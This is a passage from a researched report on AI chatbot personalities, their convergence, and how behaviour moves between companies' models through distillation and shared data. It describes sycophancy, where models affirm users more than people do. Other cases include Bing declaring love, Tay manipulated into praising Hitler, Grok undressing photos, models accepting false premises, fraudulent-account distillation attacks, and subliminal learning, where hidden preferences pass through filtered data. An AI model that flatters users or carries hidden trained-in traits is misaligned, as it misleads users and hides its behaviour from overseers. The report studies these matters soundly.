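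In November 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, Character.AI replaced open-ended chats with interactive stories for users under 18, who it said made up less than a tenth of its users. The company could give up that part of its audience but not the personas themselves, because it has little else to sell.

### Claude's designed character

Anthropic has also put unusual effort into personality, though the result is less conspicuous. In June 2024 it described character training, which it had first used on Claude 3. Staff wrote a list of traits, such as curiosity and a willingness to disagree with views that seem mistaken. Claude then generated user messages related to the traits, wrote several answers in keeping with them, and ranked the answers by how well they fitted. Anthropic trained the model on these rankings. The method needs no ratings from users, so it avoids the loop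 in which users rate praise highly and the model learns to give more of it, although staff still checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic considered having Claude adopt each user's views, but rejected this as pandering. It acknowledged that people found Claude 3 more engaging, possibly because of its character training, but said that making it engaging wasn't the main aim and that too strong a desire to be engaging would be a flaw. A spring 2025 essay in One Useful Thing called Claude 3.5 well liked and observed that chatbots' personalities, which had all started out helpful and friendly, were beginning to diverge.

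Anthropic kept the approach and described it at much greater length in the constitution of January 2026. The constitution says that Claude should not flatter users or try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code but doesn't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is good for them.

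Claude can fall short of these intentions. Their commercial appeal also hasn't been tested on its own, since coding seems to explain most of Claude's recent growth. Still, Claude's history shows that a company can grow quickly without promising a chatbot that is provocative, intimate or especially flattering.

### ChatGPT's settings and the adult mode that never came

OpenAI has tried to offer several personalities in one product. When it launched GPT‑5 in August 2025, it added four optional styles called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. In November it renamed some and added others, including candid and quirky ones, and soon after, it added separate controls for traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. Some users had complained that GPT‑4o gushed and others that GPT‑5 was cold, and the settings let OpenAI respond to both groups.

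OpenAI's plans extended beyond style to content. In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, under the principle of treating "adult users like adults". The company postponed this to early 2026, then postponed it again. A spokesperson said other work came first, including intelligence, personality and personalisation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026).

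Later in March, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The reasons appear in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times:

- Models that engineers trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If it did equally badly with minors, it would treat about 100,000 of every million teenagers as adults.
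- Advisers warned of unhealthy attachment, and one feared that ChatGPT would become a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some investors thought the "relatively small upside" didn't justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

In September 2026, the restrictions still applied and the feature had no release date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI had not formally abandoned the idea. It said in March that it would first do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment.

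Microsoft had refused to enter this market. About a week after Altman's announcement, Mustafa Suleyman, who ran its consumer AI business, said that Microsoft would not provide simulated erotica and that other companies would. Microsoft had already had trouble with two chatbots. In 2016 it withdrew Tay less than a day after release because Twitter users had got it to praise Hitler. In 2023 its Bing chatbot, a forerunner of Copilot, told a New York Times journalist that it loved him, and Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations.

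Microsoft still wanted Copilot to have a personality, but one that a family or an employer could tolerate. On the day of Suleyman's remarks, it introduced an animated face for Copilot and an optional "real talk" style in which Copilot challenges what users say.

### What edginess earns and costs

Grok is the best test of whether a provocative chatbot can hold a large audience, because it has had strong funding and a social network to promote it. The table combines figures from Osmonbekov (2026) in *Top analyst* and Gizmodo's *'MechaHitler' Is SpaceX's Problem Now*, which cites a Reuters review of government records.

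| Measure | Grok | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, first half of 2026 | 117 million | – |
| Users with a paid plan | 1.6% | ChatGPT: about 5% in 2025 |
| Business adoption | 3% | OpenAI and Anthropic: 40% each |
| US federal uses of AI with a named supplier, 2025 | 3 of over 400 | OpenAI: 234; Google: 33; Anthropic: 26 |

Grok's 117 million monthly users were a large audience for a niche product, though ChatGPT now has ten times as many in a week. Grok also depended heavily on distribution through X, yet its audience equaled only about 21% of X's 550 million users, Social Media Today calculated.

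The 1.6% figure probably understates the share of users who pay for Grok. It includes only the 1.9 million subscribers to Grok's own plans, but another 4.4 million people paid for X's premium subscriptions, through which xAI first sold Grok. If all of them had subscribed for Grok, the paying share would be 5.4%, about the same as ChatGPT's. Many surely wanted other features of X, so the true share is somewhere in between.

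Grok's weak business figures may have causes other than companies disliking its manner. Keith Snyder, an analyst interviewed by Osmonbekov, blamed the model's ability, saying that competitors "can do everything better right now". Grok also came late to government work. But a bank choosing a chatbot for its customers would have to consider the events of July 2025 even if Grok were the best model available.

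The drawbacks of selling a distinct personality are easier to document. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its shares that summer. SpaceX warned investors in its *S-1/A* filing that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode carry heightened risks of lawsuits, regulatory action and lost advertisers. It also disclosed investigations and class actions over sexualised images, including images of children, and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots.

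Around the turn of 2026, users had Grok undress photographs of real people, and Musk at first joined in by requesting a picture of himself in a bikini, as Masnick and Bode recount in *Grok stories*. Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok's Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk* reports that SpaceX reserved roughly $530 million for probable legal losses, partly because of such images. That is more than the $365 million by which combined revenue from X and Grok subscriptions grew in 2025. Most of the documented legal trouble concerns pictures, and a chatbot that was merely sarcastic would not have created the same liability. But the chatbot and the image generator both came from a company that advertised its willingness to do what others refused.

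These risks matter more to large companies than to small ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an edgy mode would attract 1 million extra users but carries a 30% chance each year of a scandal that drives away 5% of existing users. The expected loss is 1.5% of existing users a year. A start-up with 20 million users would expect to lose 300,000 and gain 1 million, so the mode is worth having. A company with 1 billion users would expect to lose 15 million for the same gain. This difference helps explain why OpenAI's investors saw little upside in erotica that smaller companies already sold.

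If so, edginess helps a chatbot get noticed but is a poor way to become the market leader, and a chatbot that succeeds with it will come under pressure to become milder. Grok's history partly fits this pattern, as SpaceX has moved much of its edginess into optional modes. The company's filing describes these modes as "more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings", which implies that the ordinary Grok is now milder.

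Musk's sales pitch has also changed. Osmani reports in *Notes on Grok 4.5* that Musk promoted the model as "Opus-class", comparing it to Anthropic's Claude Opus, but faster and cheaper. In October 2026 he said that a product called Grok Bot would use Claude Opus 5.5, along with other companies' image and music tools. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, quotes his reason as "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". A company that still saw personality as Grok's main attraction would be reluctant to let a rival's model write some of the answers.

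Grok has not become entirely like other chatbots. It still offered provocative modes in 2026, and the political dispute over its answers was more about what Musk thinks is true than about style.

### Whether settings can satisfy everyone

If one chatbot can be cynical for one user and tender for another, its default personality might stop mattering. The owner of the soup café could choose the candid style and her brother the quirky one, both from the same company. ChatGPT has gone furthest in offering this choice, and its settings probably attract some users whom a grumpier competitor might have won.

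But new users usually decide whether they like a chatbot from its default personality, before they open its settings, and many probably never open them. OpenAI evidently thinks the default matters, because it kept adjusting the default after adding the styles.

A style setting also doesn't change the model's training. Musk couldn't fix Grok's politics with a system prompt. Similarly, a model that has learned to agree too readily may still do so in a curt voice. The café owner could then mistake the brisk tone for honesty, which would be worse than obvious flattery.

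Users don't always choose what is good for them, and someone in a crisis may pick the most affirming style. OpenAI has accepted that it must decide for some groups. In August 2026 it introduced a stricter ChatGPT for teenagers and said it would try to enrol all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). OpenAI bars this version from suggesting that it has feelings for the user. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, calls the launch an admission that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful and leaves the harmful features on for adults to make money. The teen version shows that OpenAI could apply that restriction to everyone. It doesn't show that OpenAI has held back for profit, since many adults would resent the limits, and some, such as novelists, would have good reason to.

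Finally, the public associates every personality setting with the company that offers it. An erotic ChatGPT would have been optional and restricted to adults, yet investors worried that it would damage OpenAI's overall reputation. A large company can therefore offer a choice between warm and cool, or chatty and terse, at little risk, but it has strong reasons to leave extreme personalities to companies with less to lose.

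## How alike the personalities have become

Most companies now offer their stranger personalities only as optional settings, so the defaults that people meet first may be quite alike. But similarity today would not show that the personalities have converged. Two assistants might have been equally polite and orderly in 2023 and still be so now, in which case three years of competition brought them no closer. To show convergence, researchers have to measure the distance between rival assistants' personalities at several dates and find that it shrinks.

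In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) describe the personalities of leading models as converging. But they compared rival companies' models only at one time, early 2026, which can show that the models are similar but not that they have become more so. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) followed models over three years, but they measured the ideas in creative answers, and two assistants can offer the same ideas in very different tones.

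### Nine models and 144 traits

Krishna and colleagues gave a model a system prompt that named two traits, such as "playful" and "patient", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then wrote a reply, and a second model judged which trait the reply showed. The researchers repeated this 10,256 times for each model they tested, using pairs from a list of 144 traits, so each trait came up about 142 times. They treated each choice as a game between two traits and used Elo ratings to rank all 144 traits for each model.

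They tested GPT‑5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek‑V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 and small models from Mistral and Arcee AI. They chose the base version of GLM‑4.5 Air, the model before post-training, as the judge because they expected it to be less biased than a finished assistant. They concede that truly untouched base models are hard to find.

To compare two models' rankings, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

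ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of traits and d is the difference between a trait's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1. An invented example with five traits shows the calculation.

| Trait | Rank in model A | Rank in model B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patient | 2 | 3 | 1 |
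| Playful | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Poetic | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Sycophantic | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

The models are clearly alike, but most pairs are far from identical. Across the 36 pairs of real models, the average correlation was 0.763. The least similar pair was Qwen3 and Arcee's Trinity‑Mini, at 0.636, and the most similar was Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT‑5.1, at 0.906. With 144 traits, a correlation of 0.763 means that a trait's positions in two models' rankings typically differ by about 29 places (the root mean square). The difference would be about 59 places for two random rankings, and it is 18 for the Claude and GPT pair.

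The rankings contain a pattern that the average does not show. The table gives the standard deviation of each trait's rank across the nine models, so a larger number means more disagreement.

| Part of the ranking | Examples | Spread in rank |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Structured, methodical | 9.2 |
| Middle (51st to 100th) | Poetic, playful | 22.5 |
| Bottom | Foolish, sycophantic | 15.7 |

"Structured" ranked first in six of the nine models, and second, sixth and ninth in the other three. "Poetic" had a spread of 36.8 places and "playful" 31.1. In every model, traits that suit an office assistant, such as precise and analytical, rated higher than creative ones such as artistic and humorous, but the gap was much larger in some models. GPT‑5.1's creative traits averaged 757, where 1000 is neutral. On the usual Elo scale, a trait with that rating would beat an average one about 20% of the time.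 Creative traits rated closer to neutral in Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 and Mistral's model.

Some of the agreement comes from the list of traits. Any company would want its assistant to be precise and none would want it to be foolish, so two competent assistants would have a fairly high correlation even if their makers worked independently. The disagreements in the middle matter more to someone choosing between chatbots, who expects both to give orderly answers but notices that only one of them jokes.

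The judge may also have made the models look more alike. If it labeled replies "structured" just because they had headings, it would make the same mistake for all nine models, and their rankings would agree partly for that reason. Human judges could check this by reading a sample of the replies.

### From GPT‑4o to GPT‑5.1

Krishna and colleagues also ran the test on GPT‑4o, which shows how far one company's assistant moved.

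| Trait | Rank in GPT‑4o | Rank in GPT‑5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 9 | 1 |
| Patient | 79 | 17 |
| Poetic | 29 | 124 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 |

"Enthusiastic" fell 47 places and "conservative" rose 61. This fits the complaints of GPT‑4o's admirers, who said its replacement was colder. Krishna and colleagues say the two models probably came from the same pretrained model, in which case the later stages of training caused most of the change.

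By this measure, GPT‑5.1 is more like Claude Haiku 4.5 (a correlation of 0.906) than like GPT‑4o (0.831), the earlier OpenAI model that users had loved. The test included no Claude models from GPT‑4o's time, and GPT‑4o may have been just as close to those, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI moved towards Anthropic.

### A model can reject the label and still flatter

All nine models ranked "sycophantic" among their 15 least preferred traits. Yet Cheng and colleagues reported that models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. These results can both be true because the first test measured trait preferences and the second measured how often models affirmed users' actions.

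In the trait test, the model sees the word "sycophantic", an insult, next to an alternative. A low rank for that word shows that a model avoids playing a sycophant when it can choose its role. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the word never appears, and a model can side with the user while trying to be patient or kind.

Suppose the owner of the soup café asks for advice, and the model's instructions let it be either structured or sycophantic. It replies with a three-phase plan with a budget and a timetable, but doesn't mention the summer rent. The judge would reasonably record that the model chose "structured", although the reply told the owner what she hoped to hear.

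Elo ratings are also relative, so they can't show how much a model flatters or whether it flatters more than a person would. If every model began to flatter twice as much in ordinary conversation, "sycophantic" could stay near the bottom of every ranking. Counting how often models flatter in realistic conversations is a better way to measure this.

Questionnaires have a similar weakness. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (2026) reports that seven language models, most of them now old, described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. That might mean chatbots share a pleasant temperament, or only that they have all learned which answers sound good. Serapio-García, who helped develop such a test, warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable "but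 behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks".

The problem remains even when the questions are written for language models rather than people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, wrote 300 such questions covering 12 kinds of behaviour and gave them to 25 models. The models' descriptions of themselves were stable but didn't predict what they did.

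In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) examined tests of the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe people, on 244 models. Differences between models explained only 3% of the variation in scores. That figure could be low even if the models behave very differently, because a model's answers may depend mostly on how a question is worded. Zierahn and colleagues treat the result as a fault of the tests. Krishna and colleagues avoided questionnaires partly because models tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so the same model might agree both that it is outgoing and that it is reserved.

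### Similar answers to open questions

Models from different companies often produce the same ideas. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Almost all of the 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver, according to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*.

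Models from different companies sometimes used exactly the same wording. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a description of an iPhone case, DeepSeek‑V3 and GPT‑4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "sleek, without compromising". The average similarity between the two models' answers was 81%, and between DeepSeek‑V3 and a Qwen model it was 82%. Answers from the same model were also barely distinguishable from one another in nearly four out of five cases.

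Adverts for phone cases sound somewhat alike whoever writes them, so these percentages mean little without a human comparison. Other researchers have compared models with people on standard creativity tests. According to Patel and colleagues' summary of that work, models score about as well as people or better, but their answers vary much less as a group.

None of this measures personality directly, since a warm assistant and a blunt one could both compare time to a river. But people who use chatbots for writing or brainstorming may feel that two products have the same character because both keep making the same suggestions.

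### Whether the distances are shrinking

Patel and colleagues tested 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. In a standard creativity test, each model had to think of original uses for ten common objects, such as a shoe or a hammer. Each model also responded to 100 open-ended requests from real users, which Jiang and colleagues had collected.

A small language model converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two answers to the same prompt, the researchers then calculated

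distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two vectors)

Answers with the same meaning point in the same direction, so the distance between them is 0. The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and compared only models that different companies released in the same period. They then fitted a straight line to the average distance to see whether it rose or fell over time.

| Task | First period | Last period | Change per period |
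|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Real users' requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

From the first of the nine periods to the last, the fitted line falls by about 22% for the unusual uses and 4% for the requests. Companies that release many models could distort such a trend, so the researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The line sloped downwards every time.

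The direction of the trend is therefore fairly secure, but its meaning is less certain. Patel and colleagues converted each model's whole list of uses for an object into one vector. If newer models write longer lists, or introduce them in the same way, the vectors could move closer together even if the ideas are as varied as before. Patel and colleagues say further work should check answer length, among other things. They also took only one answer per prompt from each model.

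The much smaller decline for real users' requests probably reflects ordinary use better, since few people ask a chatbot for original uses of a hammer. Most of it came from 2025 onwards, so it may be the start of a trend or a temporary dip. These results make it more plausible that personalities are converging too, because the same training shapes both a chatbot's ideas and its manner, but they don't establish it.

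### Large differences in behaviour

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, found both similarity and difference in the same 18 models. They sorted each model's communication style into one of the 16 types of the Myers–Briggs test, a popular personality quiz. Sixteen of the 18 models fell into two types, "Inspector" and "Executive", which share a preference for facts, logic and definite answers.

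They also gave the models false premises to see which would object. One prompt stated that the Earth is flat and asked for help planning a drone flight to the ice wall in Antarctica. On a scale where 1 means complete resistance to such premises, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1.00 and Grok 4 scored 0.25, although both were "Executives". Two chatbots can therefore share a brisk, orderly manner and still differ greatly in whether they correct the user, which matters far more than manner when the user is wrong.

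These scores are rough. The test had only 21 prompts across four subjects, so a single reply could change a score considerably. Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge and gave its own replies full marks. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, led the design, analysis and writing, because the researchers submitted the paper to a conference that required an AI as the main author. Grok 4 scored poorly here but had a sycophancy rate of only 0.07 in xAI's own test. The two tests probably used different kinds of prompt, and a model that goes along with a flat-Earther may still resist other kinds of pressure.

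*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared how models treat one another in a much larger experiment, in which 25 models from seven companies played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. They each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

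The models scored very similarly in games where players gain by making matching choices, with a standard deviation of only 6% of the average score. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT‑5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| GPT‑4o Mini | 50.3% |
| GPT‑5 Mini | 6.3% |
| GPT‑5.4 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% |
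| Claude Haiku (two versions) | 39–40% |
| Claude Sonnet and Opus (four versions) | 69–72% |

Affonso describes OpenAI's models as becoming less cooperative and Google's as becoming more cooperative. The Google comparison is straightforward because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash belong to the same product line. OpenAI's decline appears mainly in its small models, and the larger GPT‑5.4 cooperated almost as often as GPT‑4o Mini had.

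Whether OpenAI and Google converged depends on which models one compares. GPT‑4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were 42 percentage points apart. Their small successors, GPT‑5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, were 50 points apart in the opposite direction, but GPT‑5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro were only 8 points apart.

Models with similar averages can also behave differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round, then never in the tenth, when the other player could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. But these games are played for points, and a model that cooperates in them isn't necessarily warm in conversation. Affonso found that even within the games, cooperative models didn't demand less when they bargained.

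Models also differ widely in longer conversations. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and checked for behaviour that experts consider good or bad for users. The best and worst models were 15.9 percentage points apart in showing good behaviour but 38.6 points apart in avoiding bad behaviour. One possible explanation is that all companies train hard for helpfulness but differ in how much they train for restraint. The models' ranking changed depending on which tests were used and how they were weighted, so the size of the gaps is more informative than the ranking.

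An AI judge scored these conversations too, but the researchers compared its scores with experts' judgments. A majority of the experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. If the judge's remaining errors affect all models equally, they mostly make real differences between models harder to detect. They would create false differences only if its scores favored some models' way of writing.

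Some tests now measure only a model's manner. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*, AA-PersonalityBench combines 30 judged traits into 8 indexes and adds 21 measured characteristics of how a model communicates. The firm keeps the prompts private, which makes it harder for companies to train for the test but also stops outsiders from checking what a score represents. Later Grok models score lower on flattery than rivals, but that doesn't mean they flatter less than a person would. Users may or may not notice a gap between models on an index.

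Programs that learn to recognise each model's writing can often identify which model wrote a new text. This does not prove that the models' personalities differ, because a small regular habit is enough to identify a model. If one assistant began its replies with "Certainly" and another with "Sure", a program could tell them apart almost every time, although their users might find them equally warm and ready to agree.

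### The models people use

Most of these researchers tested models through developer APIs, which leave out much of what shapes a chatbot's personality in its app. Findeis and colleagues found that GPT‑4o in ChatGPT differed in style from the API version. Each company also writes its own hidden system prompt, which could make two apps more or less alike than their underlying models.

Memory and settings also make the same chatbot vary between users. Someone who has chosen ChatGPT's candid style may find it more like Claude than like another user's ChatGPT.

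To save money, Krishna and colleagues mostly tested smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.5. They argue that models in the same family behave consistently, but Affonso found that Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 30 percentage points more often than its Haiku models. The high correlation between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT‑5.1 therefore may not hold for the larger models that subscribers use.

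They also judged only one reply per conversation, and acknowledge that a model's personality can change during a conversation. An assistant that politely corrects the café owner in its first reply may give in by its fifth, after she has objected four times. If rival assistants give in at different rates, a test of first replies would make them look more alike than a user who argues would find them.

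A direct test of convergence would run the same long conversations with old and new models from several companies, in the apps people use, and have people judge the replies. This gets harder each time a company withdraws a model, because researchers can no longer ask it new questions. They can still repeat old tests on new models. Krishna and colleagues have published their test and all the replies, and Affonso designed his set of games to be replayed as companies release new models.

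## How behaviour passes from one company's model to another's

Measurements of similarity can't show why two chatbots sound alike. One company may have copied the other, both may have trained on the same material, or both may have responded to the same demands. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need other evidence, such as account records, published methods, or a rival's odd verbal habits turning up in a new model.

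### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a company sends many questions to another company's model, collects the answers and trains its own model to predict them word by word. This training doesn't separate an answer's content from its style. If a company collects 10,000 answers from a rival's model to improve its chatbot's business advice, and most of them begin by praising the business owner's courage, its model will probably learn the praise faster than the advice. The praise recurs in thousands of answers, while a specific piece of advice, such as a warning that soup sells badly in summer, may appear in only one.

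Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found this pattern when they trained small open models on conversations with ChatGPT (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). The last column of the table compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which shows roughly the best result an imitator could achieve.

| Measure | Llama before training | Llama after the most training | Second ChatGPT answer |
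|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on a test of factual questions, the larger Llama model's score fell from 20 to 15 after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style but not its factual knowledge. They also picked up some of its caution and produced less toxic text.

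Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a group with an equally capable underlying model could easily copy another's persona. Several companies now have such models. But large companies train their models much further after any distillation, and that training can replace a copied persona, so the result doesn't show how much copying survives in today's products.

### The accusations of 2026

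In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other records. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

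The three companies mainly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic did not list warmth or humour among the targets, though a model trained on Claude's explanations of code could still pick up Claude's way of explaining. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, which it says the findings justify.

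That September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies. Most of the skills listed are technical, but some depend on manner. According to the agencies, DeepSeek sought creative writing and "coach/assistant capabilities", and Alibaba sought customer service dialogue. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT‑4o, the model whose warmth many users missed.

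The agencies list GPT‑5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 was already out in January 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT‑5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use, according to *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (相, 2026). In November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had made a similar argument in private talks in July, while saying they were open to acting against intellectual property theft. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried the report, which drew on more than 300 Chinese documents.

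Those documents are the best evidence of copying because the people who did it wrote some of them. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT‑4 and GPT‑4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether distillation happens than about its scale, legality and importance. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

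Models also pass from China to the United States, with permission. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. These developers start with the whole model, including its manner, and keep whatever they don't retrain.

### Models that give the wrong name

When a chatbot names a rival as its maker, people often take this as proof of distillation. *The Self-Assessment* (2026), a test by the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, found that 5 of 23 models named another company when first asked. Asked three times, DeepSeek V4 Pro named Claude every time, Grok 4.7 named Claude once, and MiniMax M3 gave three different names, none of them its own.

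A model can also learn the wrong name from the web, where people have posted huge numbers of chatbot conversations. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used trick prompts to make models misidentify themselves, and scored each model based on how often it claimed to be another known model.

| Model | Before assistant training | After assistant training |
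|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the higher scores in the first column to more distillation. Web text is at least as good an explanation, since these models had mostly just been trained on large amounts of text and not yet trained to be assistants. A company can also easily remove this sign of distillation. Qwen's score in the table fell to zero, which its makers could have achieved by training it to give the right name and changing nothing else.

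Bayes' rule shows how much a wrong name should count:

odds after = odds before × (chance of a wrong name if distilled / chance if not distilled)

Suppose that 80% of distilled models would sometimes give a wrong name, as would 40% of models trained only on web text. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a model was distilled should raise that to 67% after seeing it give a wrong name, which is enough to justify investigating but far from proof.

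Small habits in a model's answers can help identify the rival model it learned from. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems, while a Llama model used numbered "Step" headings in all of its answers. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) examined abstract sentence templates instead of specific wording, and found that they gave a fairly strong signal of which model had taught another. But a company can hide the obvious habits by telling the rival's model to answer in a different format.

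### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can even pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to cats, then trained a second copy of the model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named cats far more often than it had before this training.

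The effect was strong only when both models had the same starting point. When a copy learns to imitate its teacher's output, the adjustable numbers inside it shift in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did, so it also picks up the teacher's love of cats. In a model with a different starting point, the same shift has a different effect on behaviour.

Later experiments mostly support this limit. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained two student models on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of answers, while the one built on Llama did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo. Skills seem to have the same limit. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model became 16.8 percentage points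 better at counting letters after training on answers to unrelated questions from a copy of itself that had this skill, but a student built on a different model didn't improve.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, showed that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared starting point. They compared small models that differed in their initial numbers, their training text or both. Among the students that clearly acquired the preference, the typical increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when the two differed in both their initial numbers and the order of their training text. The effect also appeared when they retrained a whole model instead of using LoRA, a method that needs less computing because it trains only a small set of added numbers. This contradicts the claim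 in the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build their models from scratch, so hidden signals in numbers probably pass little behaviour between them. These signals could matter more for companies that start from the same open model and train on each other's output. Ordinary writing may be riskier than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different families of model through filtered text, so a company that deletes every compliment from a rival's answers can't be sure it has removed the tendency to flatter.

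### Shared data, raters and judges

Companies' models can also become alike without one company deliberately copying another. Gudibande and colleagues got most of their training data from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online, rather than by querying ChatGPT themselves. Any company that collects web text today will take in chatbot replies unless it filters them out. Its model can then learn to talk like a well-known chatbot before anyone decides how it should talk.

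Companies also buy training data from the same suppliers. Scale AI, which hires people to write and rate answers, worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive. Google and OpenAI then began to withdraw their business, as they had reason to fear that Meta would learn what they were training their models to do. If the same raters work for several companies and prefer cheerful answers, each company's model may become more cheerful. But each client writes its own instructions, and a firm instruction to penalise empty praise could outweigh the raters' tastes.

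The transfer of behaviour through public data is better documented. In 2022, Anthropic released a set of comparisons in which people had chosen between two answers from its models. In 2023, Meta used more than 160,000 of them, along with over a million of its own, to train the reward models that scored Llama 2's answers during training. The reward models therefore learned partly from people's reactions to a rival's chatbot. Anthropic's comparisons were a small share of the total, so their effect on Llama 2's manner may have been slight.

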